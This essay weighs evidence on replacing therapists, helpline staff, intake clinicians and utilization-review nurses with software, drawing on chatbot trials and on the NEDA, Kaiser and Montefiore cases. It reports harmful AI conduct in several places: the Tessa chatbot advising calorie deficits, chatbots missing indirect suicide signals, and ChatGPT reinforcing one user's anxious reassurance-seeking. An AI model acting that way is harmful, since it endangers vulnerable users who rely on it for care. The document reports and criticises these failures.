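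Matching balances only the characteristics in the model. About 70% of the app's users had answered advertisements or emails about the study, so they were probably keener on an app than the average patient. Two thirds had a degree, and the researchers paid participants up to £60 in vouchers. One clear mismatch in the study's data was how far symptoms interfered with work and social life. The app's users started at about 15 on a questionnaire measuring this, compared with about 11 for the patients who waited or had typed therapy. People with more severe problems have more room to improve but may be harder to treat, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

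The main outcome was a questionnaire on anxiety with scores from 0 to 21:

| Average change in anxiety score | Everyone who started | People who completed enough treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ieso's app | −5.4 | −7.4 |
| Waiting | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Face-to-face CBT | −6.0 | −6.4 |
| Typed CBT | −6.6 | −7.5 |

The non-inferiority margin was 1.8 points. Among people who completed enough treatment, the app met this margin against both kinds of therapy, but those groups are hard to compare because app users had to finish three modules to count, while face-to-face patients needed only two sessions. The middle column matters more because a service also has to treat the people who drop out. There the app met the margin against face-to-face therapy but not against typed therapy, where the difference was 1.2 points in favour of typed therapy (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0). Palmer and colleagues describe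 this result as "approaching significance" for non-inferiority. The interval also excludes zero, so the human therapists who worked by text did better than the app, though perhaps not by much.

The app did little for low mood. Depression scores fell by 1.6 points among its users and 1.0 among people on the waiting list, compared with 2.7 in face-to-face therapy and 3.3 in typed therapy. The app's content covered only anxiety, whereas a therapist can also respond to a patient's other problems.

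ieso paid for the study and employs 18 of its 20 authors, who state that they had no direct financial incentive related to the results. The company has a stake in both the app and the typed therapy, but the app needs far less labour.

These results still make a good case for the app where there is a waiting list. Suppose a course of typed therapy takes 7 hours of staff time and the app takes 2.6, including coordinators' calls. In 1,000 hours, a service could treat 143 people with typed therapy or 385 with the app. After subtracting the improvement patients make while waiting, each typed-therapy patient gains 4.7 points and each app user 3.5, so the app produces about twice the total benefit. If the service instead gives the app to the same 143 people and cuts the staff hours this saves, its patients benefit about a quarter less than they would from typed therapy.

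Clinicians in this study spent about 95% of their appointment time on assessment and discharge, so a service run this way would give its staff almost no practice in treating patients.

### Compared with a waiting list

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested a more open-ended programme. Therabot is a smartphone chatbot that generates its own replies, and the team trained it on material they developed from established forms of psychotherapy. They studied 210 American adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or who had or were at risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). For four weeks Therabot prompted its users to talk, and for another four they could start conversations themselves.

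Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Therabot's users improved more than the waiting group in all three conditions, but these percentages overstate the benefit because they are changes within the Therabot group and include natural recovery. In the ieso study, the anxiety scores of people who were only waiting fell by 15%. If Therabot's waiting group improved by a similar amount, only about half of the 31% fall in anxiety would be due to the chatbot.

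Jacobson compares the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". That comparison relies on studies of other patients, because this trial assigned neither group to a therapist. The waiting list is also a weak control, because people who expect treatment in a few weeks may put off looking for other help. Comparing against a waiting list also cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of having something attentive to talk to.

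A waiting list is a sensible comparison, though, when software reaches people who would otherwise get no therapy. Almost 75% of Therabot's users were receiving no medication or other therapy when the trial began. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and most of those patients have no therapist whom software could replace.

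Keeping users safe took staff time, because the researchers reviewed conversations and stood ready to step in. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post by a company in the field, reports that staff intervened 15 times over suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times. That is about one safety intervention for every seven users, though some users may have needed several. At the same rates, a service with 10,000 users would need about 1,400 safety interventions and 1,200 corrections every eight weeks, and staff would find most of these cases only by monitoring conversations. Heinz thinks no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Therabot's results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and Dartmouth doesn't report how many hours they spent on it.

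### Compared with human therapists

A larger trial did include human therapists. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. Licensed psychologists led the groups, which met for 90 minutes a week. Students could message Kai at any time.

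Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did (confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67), on the same 21-point scale that ieso used. It reduced anxiety by 2.15 points more than the waiting list did, so group therapy had worked no better than waiting. Outperforming a human treatment that did not work for anxiety is weak evidence for replacing one that does. The Stockholm trial had a similar problem, since its therapists' feedback had no detectable effect either.

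Kai reduced depression by 2 points more than waiting did but showed no clear advantage over group therapy. Well-being improved most with Kai, less with group therapy and least with waiting. PTSD symptoms did not differ between the three groups.

Even if software clearly outperformed group therapy, replacing the groups would save little clinician time. Twelve 90-minute sessions take a psychologist 18 hours, or 1.8 hours per student in a group of ten, which is about as much clinician time as ieso's app needs. Individual therapy takes several times more, so software could save the most time there, and a comparison with it would be the most useful. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry includes a second experiment that compares Kai with individual counselling.

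The students are also easier to treat than most patients in a public clinic. Their distress was mild to moderate (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*), and they earned course credit for taking part (ISRCTN, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*). After 12 weeks, 61% of those given Kai were still using it. About 35% of each group missed the follow-up three months later (Psychiatric News, *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*), so little is known about whether the benefits last. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, a human support team is on call at all hours and is alerted when the software detects acute distress. Shoshani, who led the trial, is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

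*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, describes a four-week trial that also compared an older chatbot, Woebot, with clinician-led group CBT. Woebot was reportedly non-inferior, but the trial reported no significance test.

Limbic, the company behind the intake chatbot used in NHS Talking Therapies, compared AI with human therapists in a study in Nature Medicine. Each of the 227 participants, who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, had one typed session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or one of those models with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts for therapeutic skill without knowing who or what had conducted the session, according to Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance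 in Psychotherapy Interactions*. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the models with Limbic's software scored higher than both the therapists and the ordinary models.

This is good evidence that AI can conduct a skilful typed conversation. A course of therapy also requires a therapist to notice when a patient is getting worse, and to change the plan when it isn't working. One session gives little chance to do either. In a similar exercise, trained graduate students rated transcripts from another chatbot. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that the chatbot managed the basics but struggled to adapt to individual needs.

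Limbic's own earlier work is a reason not to infer too much from a good session. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned people to the company's therapy app or a digital workbook. People used the app far more, but after six weeks it was about as effective as the workbook.

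### Compared with ChatGPT

A health service has less reason to pay for a therapy app if a general chatbot does just as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults, most of them in North America, to ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to no treatment. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks.

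Depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both effects are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being. The difference between the chatbots was 0.2 points, with an interval from 2.6 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.2 in favour of ChatGPT. The trial is much too small to establish that they are equally good, because that interval includes a difference about as large as the whole effect of either one.

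Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind took more effort to set up, and its fixed format may have felt repetitive.

The third group was told not to use a chatbot for psychological help, but outside a trial, people on a waiting list can open ChatGPT whenever they like. *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms* (Gilbert, 2026), a discussion paper for the British charity Centre for Mental Health, cites research in which 41% of UK adults said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. For many of them, the alternative to a health service's new app is a general chatbot they already have, so comparing the app with no treatment increasingly overstates how much access it adds.

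| Software | Compared with | People | Length | Dropout | Harms recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ieso's app | Matched NHS patients | 299 users | 9 weeks | 32% gave no final score | No serious adverse events, 10 software faults |
| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 | 8 weeks | – | 15 staff interventions over suicidal thoughts |
| Kai | Group therapy, waiting list | 995 | 12 weeks | About 35% at three-month follow-up | No serious adverse effects |
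| Limbic's model | Therapists, ordinary models | 227 | One session | – | – |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT, no treatment | 147 | 3 weeks | 37% or 52% | None |

*A dash means no figure. The entry on harms for Kai comes from Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*. Kuta and colleagues give two incompatible counts of dropout, one in their text and one in a table.*

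*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, which found a smaller average benefit than the best individual trials did. On average, the software reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points on the 27-point scale, based on the spread of scores in the Czech trial. The confidence interval excludes zero under the main method but includes it under a more cautious one. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

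For comparison, the ordinary online CBT courses that Karyotaki and colleagues analysed beat a waiting list by 2.5 points when used without a human guide. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because some of the AI trials had tougher comparison groups, but they give no evidence that a chatbot does better than a well-made set of lessons. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

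All this evidence lags behind the technology. The Czech participants, for example, used GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–25, and current models are much more capable. The pooled average may therefore understate what a new programme can do. Better models don't make up for the trials' other gaps. Few trials followed patients for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

### Harms that short trials miss

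A patient who gets worse during treatment has to reach a human clinician in time. ieso's app asked about symptoms at the start of each module, typically every one to two weeks. Someone who became suicidal the day after a check could have gone unnoticed until the next one, and someone who stopped using the app would have had no more checks. The coordinators' fortnightly calls covered much of that gap. A manager who bought the app because of the 1.6-hour figure might not realise that the calls came on top of those hours, and could cut them without seeing any change in the app.

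Open-ended chatbots can give dangerous replies. Gilbert cites Stanford research in which popular therapy chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk. When a user who had expressed distress asked about tall bridges, some just answered the question. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a recent review, describes substantial gaps in the safety and consistency of leading models, particularly over several rounds of follow-up. A chatbot could do well in a single rated session and still have this weakness.

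None of ieso's 299 users had a serious adverse event, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. These users had also passed a clinician's risk assessment.

Dependence is harder to measure, because it can look like success. Gilbert, who has worked for decades to give patients more influence over their care, describes asking ChatGPT about withdrawal symptoms from an anti-anxiety drug and getting useful information. Over the next few weeks, he turned to it more and more for reassurance, and its replies reinforced a long-standing worry about his eye movements. When he sent his therapist an account of these replies, the therapist advised him to stop at once. Gilbert came to see that earlier relationship with ChatGPT as the beginning of an addiction, though he still uses it, and uses it more during setbacks.

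One person's account can't show how common this is, but it does show how researchers might misread it in a trial. Gilbert's data would have shown frequent use and probably a strong bond with the software. The Dartmouth team was encouraged that people treated Therabot almost like a friend and sometimes used it more in the middle of the night. Those patterns could reflect comfort or dependence, and eight weeks is a short time to tell which. Gilbert's therapist noticed the problem, but patients whose therapist has been replaced by software would have to notice it themselves.

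Students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, according to Dolan. If they had recovered, this is good for them and for a service with a long queue. If some of them relapse and put off asking for help, the trial will have missed that harm because it came after the last questionnaire.

The trials also leave out many patients whom a public service has to treat. ieso's study excluded people with more severe depression, PTSD, obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, psychosis, autism or a significant risk of harm. That was a sensible precaution for a new treatment, but it means the results apply only to the simpler cases.

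Of those who took part, 80% were women and 89% were white. ieso tried to recruit a wider range of people, including by advertising in a men's sporting magazine, but had less success than it had hoped. Age does not consistently predict who will complete an app-based programme. Older people completed more of ieso's programme but were less likely to finish in the Czech trial.

Gilbert reports emerging evidence that people who face barriers to ordinary care use AI for mental health more than others do. They include young and isolated people, LGBTQ+ people, some ethnic minorities and those who have waited a long time for care. They may have the most to gain, but there is little long-term evidence on how many of them benefit or come to harm. Cuts to human services could leave more of them with little choice but to rely on software before its long-term effects are known.

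### What a trial of real substitution would measure

A direct test would randomly assign patients who would otherwise see a therapist to either the software or their usual human therapy. It would need a human treatment that clearly works, and preferably a third group on a short waiting list to confirm that the treatment worked in the trial. Kai's trial had such a group, and only the comparison with it showed that group therapy had failed to reduce anxiety.

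The trial would also need a stricter non-inferiority margin than ieso's 1.8 points. ieso's margin allows a loss of 38% of the 4.7 points by which typed therapy beat waiting, while a margin of 0.9 points would limit the loss to about a fifth. Halving the margin would raise the number of people needed in each group from 172 to about 685, by the formula Palmer and colleagues used to plan their study. If a third dropped out, a two-group trial would need to recruit about 2,000 people. That would be expensive for a small company but feasible for a programme the size of NHS Talking Therapies.

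Patients in a trial should know which treatment they are getting, because they would know in a real service. A four-week trial discussed in *Review Reports*, a set of published referees' comments, told people with a human therapist that they were talking to AI. That design is useful for comparing the content of the therapy, but it does not measure how people react when a service offers them software in place of a person.

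Researchers would also have to count all paid time, including phone calls and reading transcripts, and add the price of the software. For safety, they could record how long clinicians take to respond after the first sign of danger. They should follow everyone for at least a year, including those who drop out, and count how many later need human therapy. A course that takes 2.6 hours of staff time saves much less if many of the patients come back for another seven hours.

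Even this trial would not fully reproduce substitution, because therapists would still be available. In ieso's study, the 91 participants who came from its therapy service could leave the app at any time and go straight to a human therapist. A service that had cut its therapists' hours could not promise that. To find out what happens then, researchers would have to randomise whole services in a trial lasting several years. Some services would reduce therapist hours by a planned amount as they introduced the software, while others kept their staff. The researchers would compare everyone referred, including people for whom the software was unsuitable, and track how many therapists left and how many trainees still had patients to learn on.

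## Replacing the people who answer first: a helpline and Kaiser Permanente's intake

Outside trials, two American organisations have replaced the people who answered when someone first asked for help. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, closed its helpline in 2023 and pointed people to a chatbot. Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that insures and treats its patients, moved much of its mental health intake in California from licensed therapists to clerks and online questionnaires. The evidence on both comes from news reports, company statements and a trade union's complaints, so it is weaker than trial evidence, though it concerns real substitution.

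### The eating disorder helpline

For more than 20 years, people with anorexia, bulimia and other eating disorders could phone the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline or message it online. Nearly 70,000 people did so in its last full year (WHYY, *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*). Six paid employees oversaw about 200 volunteers (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association replaces human helpline staff with an AI chatbot*). Calls had surged during the pandemic, and the staff were burning out. Volunteer turnover was also high (Dupré, *Empathy Simulation*).

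The employees petitioned their managers in September 2022, according to their statement in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), and later voted to join a union. According to Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), which one of the employees wrote, NEDA announced two weeks after the vote that it would close the helpline and replace it with a chatbot called Tessa, and that the employees' jobs would end on 1 June 2023. Dupré puts the gap at four days, perhaps counting from a later step in the union's recognition.

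NEDA denied that the closure was connected to the union. Lauren Smolar, one of its vice presidents, said that rising demand and a largely volunteer staff were increasing the charity's legal liability and that people were waiting longer for help (Fortune, 2023). The employees called the closure illegal retaliation. The timing gives them good reason to suspect this but doesn't prove it, and their own complaints of burnout suggest that the helpline was under real strain.

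Rising wages are very unlikely to have been the main pressure, because volunteers did most of the work. Assuming each of the six employees cost $70,000 a year, their pay came to $420,000, or about $6 for each person who used the helpline. Closing it saved little money and removed a lot of human contact.

### Why Tessa's trial did not apply to a helpline

Tessa had better evidence behind it than many mental health apps. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues had designed it to deliver an eating disorder prevention programme. In a randomised trial published in 2022, they assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waiting list. After three and six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

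At the end of May 2023, just before the helpline jobs were due to end, an activist named Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose weight, aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day, and weigh herself regularly. That is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew the chatbot within about a day.

NEDA could not have predicted this from the trial, partly because the software had changed. Fitzsimmons-Craft told reporters that Tessa had a limited number of responses and was not an open-ended tool that could listen to people as the helpline had. But Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later said a 2022 upgrade had added answers written by generative AI. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

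Even the original version of Tessa would have been a poor replacement for the helpline. The trial enrolled women who did not yet have an eating disorder, but many people who contact a helpline are already ill or worried about a relative who is. The women in the trial worked through a planned series of conversations about body image, while a caller might need to find a clinic that takes her insurance or tell somebody that she has not eaten for three days. The researchers also compared Tessa only with a waiting list, not with talking to a person, which is what NEDA's helpline had offered.

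After the closure, a recording sent callers to the charity's website (Gizmodo). The site has since listed helplines run by other charities, such as the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. People can still reach a human through these, but it is unknown how many of the 70,000 a year do so, or whether the other helplines grew enough to take them.

### How Kaiser's intake changed

At Kaiser, the first conversation determines how soon a patient is seen and by whom, a process called triage. The fullest account of it comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California and has been in a long contract dispute with the company. The union has filed three complaints with the state regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care.

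Under the old system in Northern California, as NUHW (2025) describes it, a patient who phoned for help went through these steps:

1. A licensed psychologist, social worker or family therapist spoke to the patient, usually for 10 to 15 minutes.
2. The clinician took a brief history, assessed the risk of suicide or violence and made a preliminary diagnosis.
3. The clinician sent the patient to an emergency room, booked an urgent appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within 10 business days, or referred the patient to a specialist or outside provider.

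Since January 2024, a clerk has answered instead. Clerks need only a high school diploma. They read one to four questions from a script, and their calls typically last less than three minutes. If an adult reports having thought about hurting themselves or someone else in the last five days, the clerk transfers the call to a regional centre staffed by licensed therapists. Otherwise the clerk uses the answers to book an appointment or refer the patient to a treatment programme or an outside company.

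Patients with anxiety or depression can also use an online "E-Visit", which Kaiser introduced in 2023. On the opening page, Kaiser tells anyone with thoughts of self-harm to phone their clinic, and anyone in an emergency to call 911 or go to hospital. Everyone else answers up to 15 multiple-choice questions, seven from a standard anxiety questionnaire and eight of the nine on the PHQ-9 for depression. The missing question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often use the eight-question version in surveys, where nobody is available to respond to a worrying answer, but an intake service should be able to respond.

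NUHW (2026) gives the results of four test runs, with screenshots:

| Symptoms reported | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the website offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Self-care apps, classes or the number of a local clinic |
| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy from an outside company |
| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy from the same company |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy from another company, or a Kaiser therapist |

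In the minimal case, the questionnaire stopped after four questions. In the severe case, the user chose the worst answer to every question, but the website didn't indicate how soon an appointment would be. Kaiser wrote in a 2025 blog post about E-Visits in general that a health professional reviews the answers and that patients get a reply within four hours. These recommendations appeared within seconds, so a clinician could hardly have read the answers first, though one may look at them later.

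### How much of the system is AI

The documents show rules and questionnaires, with little sign of anything most people would now call AI. In Northern California, the clerk follows a short branching script. In Southern California, where the shift to clerks began in 2019, clerks type patients' answers into software from a company now called Lucet. The software calculates how severe the case is. In a description reproduced in NUHW's (2025) complaint about that region, Kaiser says a "built in logic and algorithm" prompts the clerk to book the appropriate provider. Training slides from November 2024 also direct clerks to offer services based on the software's result.

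Kaiser says the E-Visit does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, but it gave no details of the technology when asked (CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026)). The four test results are consistent with simple cut-offs on a score. Some therapists call the system AI-powered, but they mainly see its results.

The same kind of software can also support therapists. An earlier Kaiser Permanente article described installing the software, which Lucet later took over, on about 1,200 iPads at 56 sites in Northern California. Patients used it to report their symptoms, and it alerted their therapists to problems that needed immediate attention. It augmented the therapists' work, since they still saw the patients. In Southern California, by contrast, the software's score helps a clerk do what a therapist used to do.

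The legal dispute doesn't depend on the label either. California allows unlicensed staff to ask questions on behalf of licensed staff, but not to use the answers to decide when a patient needs to be seen. Its restrictions on software in decisions about medical necessity cover any "algorithm, or other software tool". According to the union, Kaiser says that clerks only ask yes-or-no questions and enter the answers. The union replies that the algorithm must then be making the decision. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, agrees with the union that a licensed professional has to decide what level of care a patient needs.

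Rogers Behavioral Health, a provider with facilities in ten states, uses more recognisable AI at intake. It works with Limbic, which also supplies an intake chatbot to NHS Talking Therapies. Staff at Rogers told Romeo (2026), in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*, that more patients had arrived in the wrong type of care since the change. They said one patient at severe risk of suicide was placed in the site's least intensive programme. Rogers says that only licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement. If so, the errors could come from clinicians relying on a poor summary, or from causes unrelated to the software.

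### Missed patients and smaller teams

In the most detailed report of harm at Kaiser, a woman phoned about a week after attempting suicide. She answered "no" to the question about the last five days, so the clerk booked a routine appointment more than a week away. Within minutes of her arrival, the therapist had her detained for emergency psychiatric care, and she was admitted to hospital that day. A therapist recorded the case on a form in March 2025. A licensed clinician would probably have asked about past attempts, though a patient can also conceal those.

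Between January and July 2025, therapists told the union about more than 70 cases of poor triage. Some patients with addictions waited up to ten business days for a therapist who could only refer them elsewhere. Other patients, who had severe symptoms, went to outside companies that handle mild or moderate cases, and those companies sent them back. These reports are credible evidence that such errors happen, but they don't show how often. The union says that Kaiser triages thousands of people each week this way. Therapists report only the errors they notice, and the union gives no comparable count for the old system.

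Staffing figures are thin as well. One triage clinician, Harimandir Khalsa, told Romeo that her team in Walnut Creek had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. Some of that work went to clerks and automated tools, and some may have moved to the regional centre. Khalsa takes almost two dozen calls a day, and on a typical day as many as a third are from patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. So even the clinicians who keep their jobs spend more time calming people whom the system has frustrated. (Romeo's publisher receives money from the union, which it discloses.)

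A smaller team can also train fewer new people. New triage clinicians at Kaiser used to spend four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally needed about a year to become fully competent. To return to the old system later, Kaiser would have to rebuild that expertise.

### Kaiser's answer and the regulators' findings

Kaiser denies that technology is replacing clinical judgment. It says licensed clinicians make triage decisions and that it trains its clerks to pass emergencies to them. Kaiser also describes the E-Visit as an additional path to care, with a phone number on every screen, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. The option is reasonable for patients who would rather use a website than speak to a stranger, but the phone number is less reassuring if a clerk with a script answers.

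Kaiser Permanente's *Update on mental health program progress* (2025) adds that the company has hired hundreds of therapists, contracted thousands of outside providers, and now meets or exceeds the state's standards for access. Those standards measure how soon patients get an appointment, so an appointment within ten days can meet them even if the patient sees the wrong kind of therapist.

Regulators have repeatedly found problems with Kaiser's mental health care, but they have not yet ruled on this system in Northern California. Because of delays in care, Kaiser agreed in 2023 to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million. In testimony published by CalMatters, the regulator's director said a state survey that began in 2022 found 20 deficiencies, 11 of them in Northern California. One was weak oversight of suicide risk screening. The survey began before Kaiser introduced the new intake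 in Northern California, so its findings cannot be attributed only to clerks or the E-Visit.

In February 2026, Kaiser agreed in a federal settlement to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. The US Department of Labor said Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires to improperly prevent them from getting care. Kaiser says the matter did not involve AI, which may well be true, since a fixed questionnaire can keep people from treatment without any AI.

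In July 2026 the state regulator confirmed that it was investigating the complaint about the E-Visit. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors has since adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). The supervisors do not regulate Kaiser, but they have some influence because the city and other local public employers paid it $508 million in premiums the previous year. Kaiser has resisted contract language under which AI would assist therapists and not replace them, a protection that nurses' unions also seek.

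| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clerks ask about suicidal thoughts from a script | Photographs of the scripts |
| Software guides booking in Southern California | Kaiser's own description and training slides |
| The E-Visit recommends care within seconds | Time-stamped screenshots of four runs |
| Clerks' calls last under three minutes | The union's account |
| No clinician reviews the decisions | Therapists' accounts, which Kaiser disputes |
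| Errors are more common than before | Therapists' accounts, with no count for the old system |

### How many missed cases the saved time is worth

Shorter calls save time on every patient but harm the few whose danger goes unnoticed. The Markup (2026) investigated Kaiser's monitoring of its call centre nurses and found it unclear how limits on call length affect patients. A hypothetical intake line shows how the time saved compares with the harm. All its numbers are assumptions, since the rate at which Kaiser misses patients in danger is unknown.

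Suppose 100,000 people call in a year and 2% of them, or 2,000, are at high risk. If licensed clinicians answer, they spend 12 minutes on each call and miss 10% of the high-risk callers, or 200 people. If clerks with a short script answer instead, they miss 25%, or 500. The clerks send the other 1,500 to clinicians, along with 5% of the callers who are not at high risk, and the clinicians spend 12 minutes on each.

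The clinicians' work falls from 20,000 hours to 1,280, which frees 18,720 hours, but the service misses 300 more people in danger. It frees about 62 hours for each additional person it misses.

If the service uses those hours for therapy, they are enough for 2,340 eight-hour courses. At 30 extra recoveries per 100 courses, the rate used in the earlier break-even calculation, those courses produce about 700 extra recoveries. Most of the 300 missed callers might come to no lasting harm, because somebody sees them within two weeks. But if 14 of them each suffer a catastrophe that people consider as bad as 50 lost recoveries, the gain disappears. If the service cuts the hours instead, there are no extra recoveries to offset the harm.

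The result depends heavily on the miss rate:

| Share of high-risk callers the script misses | Callers missed | Extra misses compared with clinicians | Catastrophes among the extra misses that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 100 | 14 (1 in 7) |
| 25% | 500 | 300 | 14 (1 in 21) |
| 40% | 800 | 600 | 14 (1 in 43) |

The share of callers at high risk matters just as much. If it were only 0.5%, a script that missed 25% of those callers would miss 75 more people than clinicians would, instead of 300 more.

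A more cautious script would miss fewer callers in danger and keep most of the time saved. Suppose the clerk also asks about any past suicide attempt, which lowers the miss rate to 12% but raises the share of other callers sent to a clinician from 5% to 15%. The extra missed cases fall from 300 to 40, and the service still frees about 16,700 hours, nearly nine tenths of the original saving. A manager who sees only the length of calls would count the longer script as a loss. To judge it properly, the service would have to check a random sample of the callers classed as routine and find out how many were in danger.

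## Twelve nurses at Montefiore and the automation of hospital nursing tasks

Nurses' unions have started to bargain over AI before hospitals introduce it. In February 2026, nurses at Montefiore Medical Center, a large hospital in the Bronx, won contract clauses on AI. Within months, their union was using one of those clauses to fight twelve layoffs. These nurses worked on insurance approvals, away from the bedside, so the case raises different welfare questions from the automation of monitoring or charting.

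### How the dispute unfolded

About 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) went on strike at several hospitals on 12 January 2026. According to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), the Montefiore nurses ratified a three-year contract a month later, with 86% in favour. It raises pay by more than 12% and contains their first safeguards on AI. (Many reports say the Montefiore nurses were out for 41 days. That figure fits NewYork-Presbyterian, where, as Fortune reported, the union reached a tentative deal only on 20 February.)

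Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) quotes two of the clauses. One requires the hospital to meet with the union "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines patient care, to avoid those effects. The other bars the hospital from requiring nurses to use AI that overrides their reasonable clinical decisions.

When the twelve nurses returned to work, they had to use a tool from Datavant, which describes itself on its website as an AI platform. Prism (2026) reports that they expected the tool to help only with the backlog from the strike, but the hospital told them to keep using it after the caseload returned to normal. On 6 May a union representative told them that Montefiore planned to eliminate their jobs. The hospital sent layoff letters on 28 May, with 45 days' notice, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore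 nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). The jobs ended in July, which is the date many accounts give.

The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because Montefiore sent the letters without first meeting with the union. It has since filed a second grievance because the nurses suspect that managers are doing union members' work that Datavant was supposed to cover. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) found no reported ruling on either grievance by 8 December.

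Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denies that it replaced the nurses with Datavant, which it describes as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, one of the nurses, said managers had told staff that the program was not AI. Executives also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. But if the hospital doesn't know what the technology is, it can't be sure that it isn't AI.

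The clause seems weak even if the union wins. As reported, it requires the hospital to hold a meeting but not to keep the posts. It also depends on whether a vendor's product counts as AI. The California rules at issue at Kaiser avoid this problem by covering any algorithm or software tool. The ban on overriding clinical decisions does little to help nurses who no longer make those decisions.

### What the twelve nurses did

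The twelve nurses worked in utilization review. According to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), these nurses read patients' charts, make the case to insurers for covering the care doctors order, and deal with denials. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years and in this department for six, said her work often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge plans (TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026)). No account describes the twelve giving bedside care in this job. If the new system works badly, the likely harms are delayed operations, early discharges and unexpected bills.

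In some of this work, nurses seek payment from insurers for treatment that patients have already had, which mostly moves money between insurers and hospitals. Patients could gain if software took over the routine files and the nurses moved to the wards. Working 1,800 hours a year each, the twelve could provide two or three extra nurses at all hours across the hospital's three campuses combined. Their contract lets them use their seniority to claim other posts at the hospital, but some are retiring instead. Patients also gain nothing if the nurses who move only take posts that other nurses would have filled.

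The nurses worry most about unusual cases. Shuler said most of her cases were complex and did not fit a template, and she asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. That would be a sensible compromise, since software could still prepare the file. Nobody has published Montefiore's denial rates before and after the change, so the nurses' prediction that patients will lose approvals is untested.

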